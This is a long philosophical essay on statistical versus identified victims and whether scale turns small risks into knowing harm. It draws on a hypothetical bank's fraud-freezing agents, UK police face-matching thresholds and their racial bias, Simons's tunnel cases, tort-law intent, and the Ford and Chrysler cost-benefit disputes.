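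The known error rate should therefore change the rule about bystanders. Suppose the army sincerely believes that killing one combatant can justify up to five bystanders' deaths, which is a very permissive view. If there is a 10% chance that the target is not a combatant, the strike can justify only 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, expected innocent deaths. The target himself accounts for 0.1 of those, so the limit for bystanders is 4.4. A strike that is likely to kill five bystanders fails the army's own standard. A fixed limit also doesn't account for how much each target matters, since it allows as many bystander deaths for killing an army cook as for killing a general.

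The commander could pass the test of whether the plan needs the harm and still fail Walzer's. Suppose the army strikes targets at home at night because they are easier to find there. The plan would succeed even if their families were away. But the army could wait until each target is alone, at the risk of losing him, and if it never accepts that risk, it is not doing much to spare the families.

Duff's defence of mistaken convictions relied partly on the willingness to correct them. The bank can unfreeze an account and refund a late fee. The army can compensate relatives, but it can do nothing for the people it killed, so nearly all of its defence must depend on the checks it made before the strike.

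## Statistical and identified victims

When the manager chose threshold A, the woman who could not pay her rent was one of 980,000 honest customers, and the bank had no reason to think about her in particular. Two weeks after the freeze, a clerk has her name, her payslips and a letter from her landlord on his desk. Most people would find it harder to turn her away now than to choose A, although the freeze does her the same harm either way. That reaction might indicate what the manager owes her, or it might only reflect how sympathy works.

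The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to the contrast in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), an essay about how much a society should spend on preventing deaths. He observed that strangers will send money if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live a little longer, but few people are moved when they hear that hospitals will get worse without a new tax and slightly more patients will die. Philosophers now call the girl an identified victim and the extra patients statistical victims.

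Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, counts a victim as identified even if nobody knows the victim's name. One of his examples is a man lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. Another is Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. The statistical victims are whoever will have a similar crash tomorrow, and the children who will fall into wells next year unless someone caps the wells better.

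### Four differences that usually come together

Schelling's girl has a name. It is already settled that she is the one who will die, her death is close to certain without the operation, and she is ill now. None of this is true of the hospital patients, so the contrast cannot show which of the four differences matters. Other cases separate them:

- **Whether anyone knows the victim's name.** Rescuers who hear tapping under a collapsed building do not know who is there, but nobody would think that a reason to dig more slowly.
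- **Whether the victim is already determined.** A hospital learns that one of the 1,000 patients it treated last month received infected blood. It is settled which patient that was, although nobody can tell until the tests come back.
- **How concentrated the risk is.** One expected death can come from one person who is certain to die, or from 1,000 people who each face one chance in a thousand.
- **Whether the harm is present or future.** A child with an inherited disease may stay healthy for twenty years after the diagnosis. People who ate from a bad batch of food may be ill at home before any doctor has heard of them.

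The infected blood example also shows that how concentrated a risk is depends on whose information we use. On the hospital's evidence, each patient has a one in a thousand chance of having received the blood, although in fact one patient did and the other 999 did not.

At the bank, the wrong freezes pass through several of these conditions in turn.

| | Before launch | After scoring, before freezing | After a successful appeal |
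|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bank name the victims? | No | It can name the suspects, but not the honest people among them | Yes |
| Is it settled who they are? | Mostly not | Yes, unless someone steps in | Yes |
| How likely is a wrong freeze? | About 1% for each customer | About 35% for each person on the list | Certain |
| When does the harm happen? | Later in the year | Within moments | Now |

Before launch, the victims are purely statistical. No investigation could identify everyone whose account the agents will freeze, because many of the transfers that will raise people's scores have not happened yet.

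At threshold A, the agents flag about 76 accounts on an average day, and about 27 of them belong to honest people. After scoring, the bank knows the name of every flagged account holder but not which of them are honest. These people are somewhere between statistical and identified, and neither term fully describes their position.

This middle stage may last less than a second. If the agents score an account and freeze it in one step, nobody at the bank sees a list before the freeze. If the manager builds in a one-hour hold, a clerk can ring all 76 people. So the manager partly decides whether the same 27 honest people are listed by name before they are harmed or only afterwards.

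Suppose a bank freezes an honest woman's account on suspicion of fraud, and she appeals. A clerk accepts her payslips on a Friday afternoon, but the team that lifts freezes has gone home until Monday. Over the weekend, the bank is keeping someone it knows to be honest from her own money. That is no longer an error of the policy, and the bank can't excuse it by pointing to the difficulty of telling honest people from fraudsters.

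Her appeal does not help the customers who did not complain. If 2,000 of the year's 9,800 honest holders appeal and win, the other 7,800 are still among the 25,800 whose accounts remain frozen. These 7,800 customers are suffering now and it is already settled who they are, but the bank cannot pick them out. Customers who speak the language badly or work while the phone line is open will tend to stay in this group. If being identified by the bank gave victims a stronger claim by itself, people who are good at complaining would have stronger claims than people who are bad at it.

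### Do identified people have a stronger claim?

One argument for giving identified victims priority over statistical ones is that their risk is concentrated. Imagine a mining company that can either rescue one trapped miner or buy equipment that will cut the risk of death next year by 1 in 5,000 for each of 10,000 miners. The equipment should save two lives. But if we compare the miners' claims one at a time, the trapped miner will almost certainly die without rescue, while the equipment would reduce each of the others' risk only slightly. Someone who thinks we should answer the strongest individual claim, rather than add up small ones, would therefore rescue the trapped miner.

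The obvious reply is that two miners will die next year without the equipment, and each of them will lose as much as the trapped man would have. There is also disagreement about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. In either case, the argument for rescuing the trapped man does not depend on his name or on anyone having met him, and it would apply equally to an unknown miner tapping on a pipe.

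A different argument appeals to a special duty of rescue. Someone who comes across a drowning child has to help, if helping is reasonably safe, because the child is in danger now and the passer-by is there. People who left Jessica McClure in the well would have been abandoning a child they could hear. Nobody stands in that relation to the children who may fall into wells next year. The duty to Jessica also ended once she was out, whereas a duty to prevent every future accident would have no natural end.

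This argument fits ordinary morality well, but it can lead to bad policy. A county that refuses to pay for well caps but spends heavily to rescue each child who falls in may see more children die, and spend more money, than a county that buys the caps. A defender of the duty to rescue can accept this and say that the county also has a duty to prevent accidents, which it is neglecting.

Daniels at first thought that people's preference for identified victims had no moral force. The arguments on both sides, some consequentialist and some not, persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree. He considers this disagreement itself a problem for political philosophy, because governments have to choose policies for citizens on both sides. A bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a manager who assumes that unnamed customers count for less cannot expect all of them to agree.

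The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has objected to giving statistical victims any less weight, on the grounds that the people who die are always real. The word "statistical" describes how little we know about the victims when we decide, and it stops being accurate once the harm occurs. At the bank, each of the 9,800 wrong freezes affects a particular person with bills to pay.

Heinzerling's point refutes the view that statistical victims matter less because they are less real, but it doesn't refute the argument from concentrated risk. Defenders of that argument can agree that the two miners are real and still say that each had only a small claim beforehand. The remaining disagreement is about when to assess people's claims.

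If harm to unnamed people were easier to justify than the same harm to named people, the manager could make the policy morally better by removing the name column from the daily report. But the agents would freeze the same accounts and the same people would miss their rent, so nothing worth caring about would have improved. To exclude this case, a supporter of the discount would have to limit it to ignorance that the bank could not reasonably remove, as Atiq did in his reply to Kolber.

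### Rescuing people and harming them

Schelling's girl and the child in the well are both in danger from something the donors did not cause, and the question in each case is whom to help. The bank's own policy endangers the honest customers, so several of the arguments above no longer hold in their case.

The argument from rescue does not apply here. A passer-by can plead that she cannot save everyone, but the bank only needs to stop freezing honest customers' accounts. Nor is the duty endless, since anyone can avoid harming people by leaving them all alone. If a sweet factory knowingly ships a batch with a piece of glass in one sweet, it would be bizarre for the owner to argue that the child who bites on it has a weaker complaint because she was only a statistical victim when the lorry left.

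The argument from concentrated risk still applies here, because it depends on how much each person stands to lose and not on where the danger came from. A similar idea in law, the special stringency principle, holds that knowingly putting a high risk on a few people is harder to justify than spreading an equal total risk over many. This supports the manager, since a 1% chance of a wrong freeze for everybody is easier to defend than a policy that picks 9,800 honest people in January and freezes their accounts on purpose. But it is easier to defend because the bank has spread the risk thinly, and the manager's not knowing the victims' names does not strengthen the defense.

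Missed frauds are different because the bank is in the position of a rescuer. A customer who calls while somebody is emptying her account is much like the child in the well, and a clerk would be wrong to put her on hold to work on next year's fraud model. The bank owes her immediate help, but it doesn't follow that it may freeze a larger number of honest customers' accounts to prevent cases like hers, since a duty to rescue someone rarely includes permission to harm a bystander.

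### What the experiments can settle

People give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, a tendency psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In the best-known experiments, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people to fill in a questionnaire and then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than those who read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Telling participants about the effect beforehand reduced donations from those who read about Rokia but did not increase donations from those who read the figures.

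Later work has made the effect look weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled earlier experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis and found only a small average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then repeated the 2007 research as a registered report, for which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects the data, and did not find the effect. These results do not prove that the effect never occurs, but they are a reason to be cautious about the claim, often made in popular books, that human beings are built to care about one person and ignore a million.

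The experiments also vary several things at once. An appeal about Rokia gives a name and a personal story and concerns fewer people in need than an appeal about food shortages, so we can't tell from a difference in donations which of Schelling's four contrasts caused it. Participants were also deciding whether to help strangers, not choosing a policy that would harm some of them.

Measuring the identified victim effect perfectly would not settle whether the difference between identified and statistical victims matters morally. If the effect were very strong, people might be responding to a real moral difference or making a common mistake. Donors may well give more to good-looking children, for example, but that would not show that those children have a stronger claim to food. Even if there were no effect, people might be overlooking a difference that matters. A strong effect with a morally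 irrelevant cause, such as the quality of a photograph, would give us some reason to distrust our intuitions about identified victims, but the mixed evidence also makes that argument harder to support.

The research is more useful as a warning about how managers might make decisions. Suppose the bank uses threshold B, and a newspaper runs a story about a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraud that the agents missed. In response, the manager switches to A, which stops 4,000 more frauds a year but freezes 7,840 more honest customers, who have had no such publicity. Switching may still be the right decision, but the pensioner's story is not a reason for it, because the manager already knew that B would miss 6,000 frauds. The manager could make the same mistake in the other direction if the newspaper ran a story about the woman with the rent instead.

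### The police face-matching case

British police use a similarity threshold that raises these questions about real people. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When police have an image of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, software compares it with those photographs and returns the ones that meet the threshold. Forces make about 25,000 such searches a month. The software only suggests matches, so it is not an AI agent. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a suggested match by eye, and police must look for other evidence before they act on it.

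The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software by comparing photographs of 401 volunteers with a collection of about 180,000 custody images, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the collection included a picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned a match above the threshold.

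| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is unreliable because a single false match would produce roughly the white rate. At 0.70 the ratio falls to between four and five, but the software is far worse for Black people than at 0.80, returning a wrong match in half of these searches. The rate at 0.80 also differs between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%), though the test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% is uncertain by a few percentage points either way.

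The 5.5% is the share of searches using a picture of a Black person that returned a false match, not a Black person's chance of becoming a suspect by mistake. A false match does not harm the person in the submitted picture, but it may harm someone else whose photograph is on file. The National Physical Laboratory found that this other person is usually, though not always, from the same demographic group.

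Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a government-commissioned review by the same laboratory found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs learned of this in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, instead places both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal in November 2024.

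At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and fewer than 2% of the correct ones. That would suggest the police mainly lost bad leads, but the volunteers' pictures were in focus and generally of good quality, even though the lighting varied. With blurred street footage, a higher threshold may discard many more correct matches. So we can't calculate, as we could for the bank, how many offenders would be missed for each person spared wrongful suspicion.

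The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office claims that at that threshold the software found the correct person in over 99% of the test searches where there was one to find. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large.

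### Are the members of a group still statistical victims?

A Black woman whose photograph is on file can tell from the laboratory's table that the software is more likely to misidentify people like her, but neither she nor the police know whether it will ever return her picture. If each false match for a Black woman at 0.80 returned one photograph, always of another Black woman, then each of the roughly 30,000 photographs of Black women in the test had about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being returned in any one such search. By the four tests, she remains mostly a statistical victim, because although the police have her name, it isn't settled that she will be harmed, her risk in any one search is small, and any harm lies in the future.

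Groups can, however, be drawn more and more narrowly until one contains a single person. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the software scored their faces about as similar as two pictures of the same person. If a burglar has an honest twin, and only the honest twin's photograph is on file, the police could name the likely victim of a false match before they ran the search. Risk rises by degrees from the average member of the public to the twin, and knowing someone's race, sex and age helps to place her in that range.

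How the harm is divided between groups depends on whom the police actually search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top suggestion in searches for people not on file, assuming the searches matched the mix of people the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, about 56% of the wrong top suggestions would be Black or Asian people, although these groups made up under 18% of the arrests in the calculation. White people would still account for about 43%, because the police search for so many more of them. Describing the victims only as Black or Asian would therefore leave out a large share of them.

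"Statistical victim" still accurately describes what the police know about any one person. But a member of an over-represented group has a complaint that an ordinary statistical victim lacks. She can object that the police knowingly chose a setting that puts more of the errors on people like her. She can object before anything happens to her, and even if the software never returns her picture. An honest bank customer who faces the same 1% risk as everybody else can object to the size of the risk, but she can't say that the bank gave her more than her share.

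This complaint also weakens an excuse available to people who set thresholds, which is often true, that nobody could have known who would suffer. The police chiefs who went back to the old threshold could not have named the victims, but they knew a good deal about who they would be. According to Wilding and Boffey, the chiefs' own documents acknowledged that the higher setting significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex.

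In a statement that DESIblitz published, the police council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This is the right kind of reason, because the victims of a burglar whom the police fail to catch are statistical victims too. It would be inconsistent to insist that wrongly suspected people are real while treating future burglary victims as an abstraction. But a possible match is only a lead, so the chiefs would need to show that the extra matches led to the arrest of offenders. Two years later, according to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

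The chiefs also say that officers' checks protect people from the bias. If every officer made these checks properly, a false match would do little harm to the person matched, but the inspectors' findings suggest that the checks are hard to rely on. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers trusted the software too much and took inappropriate action. Forces are supposed to audit at least 1% of their searches, but 22 of them sent in incomplete figures or none. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

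Poor records affect who can become an identified victim. If officers investigate a man because of a false match and then rule him out, he may never learn that he was a suspect. The police had his name, but no one will count him as a victim. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The affected groups could hardly have objected to the threshold in 2024 when even the regulator did not know about the problem.

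A better system may make the choice easier. The laboratory also tested a replacement made by Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it found every correct match and returned no false ones for any group over a range of thresholds. Any system does better under test conditions than in use, so the police should expect some errors. In November 2026 they were still trialling the replacement, and Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported that the government planned to make it available to forces the following year. The more errors the replacement would avoid, the harder it is to justify continuing to use the old software at a low threshold.

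Some people wrongly arrested after a face match are known by name. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, 26. Officers arrested him at his home in Southampton after software used by Thames Valley Police matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. Nothing published shows that the bias or the 2024 reversal caused his arrest. If the match came from the national database, the similarity score for his photograph would show whether the higher threshold would have kept him off the list.

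## Whether scale turns small risks into knowing harm

Criminal law treats people who knowingly hurt someone more severely than people who only risk doing so. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American state laws, people cause a harm knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it, and recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. A bank manager who picks threshold A seems to cause wrongful freezes knowingly. If each of the 980,000 honest customers has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful freeze each year, the agents will wrongly freeze between about 9,600 and 10,000 accounts in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. But if the bank had only one honest customer, that customer would face the same 1% risk, and nobody would say the manager knew that the agents would freeze the account.

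It would be odd if the manager did something worse to each customer just because the bank had more of them. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons tries to explain where the reasoning that leads to this conclusion goes wrong. He separates statistical knowledge, an awareness that an activity will almost certainly harm someone, from individualized knowledge, an awareness that an act will very probably harm a particular person.

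### Four people who expect to hurt someone

Simons uses imaginary cases. Agatha builds a tunnel and takes every reasonable precaution, but the project is so large that she knows some workers will be seriously injured. Bertha builds a similar tunnel with weaker precautions, which raises injuries by about 30%. Clara sees a man in the road and drives over him. Eleanor crushes a worker trapped in her tunnel because it is the only way to save the tunnel.

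Most people would let Agatha go ahead, since otherwise we would have no tunnels, and probably no bridges or hospitals either. Bertha deserves blame. If Agatha's tunnel injures ten workers, Bertha's injures thirteen, and she could have prevented the three extra injuries at a reasonable cost. Even so, few of us would put her in the same class as Clara, who hurt only one man.

Neither certainty nor the number of victims explains why Clara is worse than Bertha. With hundreds of workers on site for several years, Bertha can be practically sure that someone will be injured, whereas the man in front of Clara's car might roll clear. Bertha's poor precautions also hurt more people than Clara's car did.

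Eleanor's case also rules out the explanation that Clara simply had no good reason for what she did. Eleanor has the same reason as Agatha, since both want the tunnel. If the project is big enough, Agatha can be right to build it even if she expects several deaths. Eleanor would kill only one man, yet it seems clearly wrong for her to do so.

Simons accounts for these judgements with two principles:

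- A person's culpability does not rise merely because they repeat the same kind of act, or expose more people to the same kind of risk.
- Knowingly concentrating a grave risk on one person needs a special justification.

Under the principle about repetition, Agatha's knowledge of the total does not count against her. Under the principle about concentration, Eleanor acts wrongly, because a benefit that justifies a small risk to each of several hundred workers may not justify a nearly certain death for one of them.

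Bertha's figures still matter on this account. They show that she knew of the danger, so she cannot plead ignorance. They may also make her reckless rather than merely careless, but they do not make her case the same as Clara's.

### Multiplying both sides

The argument for the principle about repetition is a piece of arithmetic. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability that an injury will happen without it, and L how bad the injury would be. On the usual cost-benefit test of negligence, it is reasonable to leave the precaution out when

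B > P × L.

Someone who faces the same choice n times compares n × B with n × P × L. The n cancels, so if skipping the precaution is reasonable once, it is reasonable every time.

Suppose a guard rail costs $1,000 and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that we count as a loss of $1 million. The rail prevents an expected loss of only $100, so a builder may reasonably leave it out. A builder who leaves out 10,000 such rails can expect an injury, but preventing it would have cost $10 million. The builder can be far more confident that an injury will occur than with a single rail, but the case for installing the rails is just as weak.

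If the rail costs only $50, however, leaving it out is negligent even once, and the small risk added by each missing rail doesn't excuse Bertha. A courier who reads his phone while driving for thirty years may be almost certain to hit somebody eventually. By then he has been careless thousands of times and has a great deal to answer for, but he has never done what Clara did.

Simons makes an exception for harms that have a threshold. A river may absorb one barrel of waste without hurting anyone, while a thousand barrels poison the town downstream. L then differs between barrels, so the n no longer cancels. The bank could face a similar threshold if its clerks can sort out 27 wrong freezes a day but not 270, because the extra cases would make everybody wait longer. Simons also makes an exception for repeated defiance. A builder who ignores one safety order may have been busy, but one who ignores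 twenty is showing contempt for the people the orders protect.

The cancellation also fails when part of a precaution's cost is fixed, which probably matters more for large organisations than either of Simons's exceptions. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi describes a lawsuit over the rear-door latch of a Chrysler minivan. By the company's figures, a better latch would have cost a one-time $100,000 for new tooling, plus $0.50 per vehicle. That comes to $100.50 per van for a workshop making 1,000 vans, and $0.60 per van for a company making a million. If the better latch removed an expected loss of $1 per van, keeping the old one would have been reasonable for the workshop but not for the large company.

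Most software improvements take about the same work however many people they help. An extra check in the bank's agents, for example, takes about as long to write whether it spares ten honest customers or all 9,800 from a wrong freeze. A large bank therefore has fewer excuses for a 1% error rate than a small one, even though the risk to each customer is the same. Scale makes the manager's duty more demanding, but the manager still does not knowingly impose a wrong freeze on any particular customer.

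### Where tort law draws the line

American courts have faced the same puzzle because in tort law, which covers private lawsuits over injuries, a person intends a harm if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Read literally, this definition would make every railway company an intentional wrongdoer, since it can be sure that its trains will injure some people over the years.

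The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, tries to prevent this result in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that courts often follow. It advises courts to apply the substantial-certainty test only if the defendant knows that the harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. Clara and Eleanor each know of a particular victim. The railway's passengers and the bank's customers are too many and too scattered to count as such a class.

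The criterion mostly gives sensible results, but the size of the class is only a rough proxy for what Simons thinks matters. If a company expects to kill one person in a village of twenty, each villager faces a 5% risk, but if it expects to kill one person in a country of twenty million, each person's risk is tiny. A small class usually means a concentrated risk, but not always. A tunnel crew of forty is also a small class in a localized area, and if Agatha's tunnel takes long enough to build, she may be almost certain that one of the forty will break a leg. On a literal reading, she would intend the broken leg, while a builder with 4,000 workers and the same safety record would not.

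This creates a problem in the bank's case. If the agents freeze accounts as soon as they score them, nobody at the bank ever sees a group smaller than its 980,000 customers. If the manager adds a one-hour hold, the bank sees the day's 76 or so flagged customers before it acts. A court would probably not count them, because they don't live in one place, but they are a much smaller class than the whole customer base. It would be perverse to treat the bank as closer to an intentional wrongdoer because it added a hold that let it look at these customers first.

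In 1973, Ford estimated what it would cost to prevent fires caused by leaking fuel and how much preventing them would save. The calculation is a notorious example of how a risk can seem very small or terrible depending on how one describes it.

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
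| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The 180 deaths amount to a risk of about 1 in 69,000 per vehicle. The change would have cost $11 per vehicle and prevented a loss of about $4, or $137.5 million and $49.5 million in total. The ratio is about 2.8 to 1 either way, as Simons's argument predicts. Critics and defenders of the decision should therefore react to the 180 deaths as they do to the $4 loss and the 1 in 69,000 risk per vehicle.

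A critic can properly attack the column of values. With the other entries unchanged, the two sides balance when a death counts for about $690,000, so anyone who thinks a life is worth more than that should conclude that the fuel systems needed changing. This objection to the weights would be just as good if Ford had made only one car.

Ford prepared the calculation for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The figures covered new American cars and light trucks in general, and the $200,000 came from the regulator's work. In 1991, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected popular accounts that treat the calculation as Ford's reason for not repairing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind.

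### A rifle on a timer

Armour's Programmed Rifle case is a harder test for Simons's account. Someone loads a rifle with 99 blanks and one live round in an unknown order, sets it on a timer and walks away. Suppose it fires once at each of a hundred people. Each person faces a 1% risk of death, and one of them will certainly die.

Almost everyone would call this murder. But no single person faced more than a 1% risk, and Simons says that multiplying a risk does not make it more culpable. A natural explanation is that the owner of the rifle committed himself in advance to all hundred shots. He made one decision, a machine carried it out, and that decision was sure to kill someone. This explanation would also count against the bank manager, who makes one decision that a machine carries out many times.

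Simons answers that the shooter is culpable because he has no justification, and that his advance commitment is irrelevant. We can test this by removing the timer and having the man pull the trigger himself once a day, with a new decision each morning and a fresh 1% chance of a live round. Over a hundred days, he has a 63% chance of killing at least one person. He could stop at any point and no death is ever certain, but his behaviour is still monstrous from the first day.

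The next case keeps the timer but adds a justification. A doctor programs a machine to give a drug to a hundred patients overnight and goes home. The drug will save twenty patients who would otherwise die, but a side effect is certain to kill one of the hundred, and no test can predict which. This doctor has also made a single decision that a machine will carry out and that will certainly kill an unidentified person, but she has done her job well if there was no safer drug.

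These variations support Simons, but multiplying a risk still seems to matter. It is hard to believe that the man with the timer is no worse than someone who fires once at one person with a 1% chance of a live round. The best reply is that the man has committed a hundred serious wrongs instead of one. None is worse than the single shot, but he has a hundred times as much to answer for. The same reply applies to a manager whose threshold is unjustified, so Simons's principle does not excuse someone who exposes a million people to a small risk for a bad reason.

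Committing oneself in advance is also morally objectionable because it removes the chance to stop. The man who fires by hand might realize after ten days that he should stop. The manager is in a better position than the owner of the rifle, since the bank can change the threshold at any time. But this means that a manager who reads each month's complaints and leaves the threshold alone has made the decision again, with better information than before.

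The rifle points at each person in turn, and the bank's agents act on one account at a time. At Agatha's tunnel, by contrast, nobody does anything *to* the worker who gets hurt; a beam slips, or a truck reverses without warning. A customer who only just crosses threshold A is probably innocent, but the agents still lock her out of her money. If a clerk froze her account by hand on that evidence, he would be knowingly concentrating a large risk on one person, and he would need a good justification.

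The manager can point out that most freezes, though not all, are much less serious harms than a bullet or a crushed worker. But the manager can't reasonably claim that spreading the risk thinly over all the customers removes the need for special justification. A policy that has agents do certain things to people has to include a justification for those things.

### When permitted risks add up

Simons's arithmetic depends on weighing costs against benefits. Many people think that some wrongs, such as killing or punishing an innocent person, should never be weighed this way, and multiplying small risks across many cases causes more trouble for their view. Nobody can be completely certain that another person is guilty, so an absolute ban on harming the innocent needs a limit on how much doubt is acceptable. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*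 (2006) that any such limit leads to a contradiction.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them, but an absolutist says it is forbidden if he is innocent and has no idea of the danger. Suppose the absolutist permits shooting when the chance of innocence is at most 5%. The chance for this skier is 4%, so we may shoot him. Then a second skier heads for a different slope with ten other people below, and the chance that he is innocent is also 4%, so we may shoot him too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.8%, which is over the limit, so apparently we may not shoot both, even though we may shoot each of them considered separately.

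The problem grows quickly with the number of acts. The table shows this, assuming that each act has exactly a 5% chance of wronging an innocent person and that the chances are independent.

| Number of acts | Chance of wronging at least one innocent person | Expected number wronged | Risk allowed per act if the total chance must stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.1 | 2.5% |
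| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 0.05% |

Michael Huemer made a related argument in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) against all theories that give one kind of reason absolute priority over another. He thinks there are three ways to apply such theories to risk, all of them bad. If they apply only when we are certain, they hardly ever apply. If they apply to every risk, they make absurd demands, and no court could convict anyone. If they set a limit in between, they will permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

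An absolutist might apply the limit to the combined risk of everything a person or institution does, as in the last column of the table. This leads to strange results. A court that convicts 10,000 people would need the chance of innocence in each case to be at most about 1 in 195,000, but it could relax that standard by splitting into a hundred smaller courts. A judge who had already reached the limit would have to acquit the next defendant however strong the evidence was, and that would be hard to explain to the victim.

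If we instead apply the limit to each act and ignore the total, the result depends heavily on how we count acts. When the bank's agents freeze a hundred accounts one after another, each freeze may be within the limit. But if a clerk freezes all hundred by pressing one button, that single act is nearly certain to wrong somebody, even though nothing the customers care about differs between the two cases.

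Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggested a better answer in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that a ban of this kind protects people individually, so what matters for each skier is how likely he is to be innocent. Shooting the second skier does not make the first more likely to have been innocent, and gives him no new complaint. So if we may shoot each of them, we may shoot both. This fits Simons's view that it is the risk concentrated on one person that needs special justification.

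The answer resolves the contradiction, but it sets no cap on the total number of mistaken freezes. If the agents freeze a million accounts, each with a 4% chance that the owner is innocent, they will freeze about 40,000 honest people's accounts without ever exceeding the limit for a single case. Anyone troubled by that number needs a reason to object beyond the limit itself.

The remaining option is to give up the absolute ban and weigh wrong freezes against missed frauds. A bank that freezes an account only when the chance of innocence is at most 5% is in effect counting a wrong freeze as 19 times as bad as a missed fraud. If a hundred accounts sit exactly at that limit, the bank expects to freeze five honest ones and stop 95 frauds, so the harm (5 × 19) equals the benefit (95). With a thousand accounts both are 950, and they stay equal at any scale, so no contradiction arises. However,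 enough stopped frauds could then justify anything, even freezing the account of a woman the bank knows to be honest.

A combination seems more plausible than any of these alone. The chance of wronging any particular person should stay under some limit, and the policy's benefits should also justify its total harm. The manager must still decide which chance the limit applies to. Before the year begins, each honest customer has a 1% chance of a wrong freeze, which is well under a 5% limit. But when an agent freezes an account, the chance that its holder is honest averages 35% at threshold A and 12% at threshold B, both above that limit.

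### Jurors who punish companies for doing the sums

If Simons is right, a company that calculates how many people its product will hurt is no more culpable than one that makes the same product without calculating this. Juries often seem to disagree. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and come on top of compensation, to people severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's comparison of the risk of fire with the cost of a different design. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In the minivan latch case, which followed the death of a six-year-old boy, a jury set punitive damages of $250 million against Chrysler, but an appeals court threw them out.

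Viscusi ran an experiment with almost 500 jury-eligible people to test whether the analysis itself was turning jurors against companies. Each person read one scenario about a car accident, and the scenarios differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Even a sound analysis showing that the safety improvement was not worth its cost did not make punitive damages less likely. In his working-paper summary, Viscusi reports a stronger result, that such analyses made punitive awards more frequent.

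Both summaries report that jurors imposed a larger penalty when the company followed government practice and put a higher value on a human life. This is strange, because a company that uses a higher value will pay for more safety features, so if anything it deserves a smaller penalty. Viscusi attributes the result to anchoring, in which jurors who have to put a figure on a punishment start from the number at hand, here the company's value for a life, and adjust upwards.

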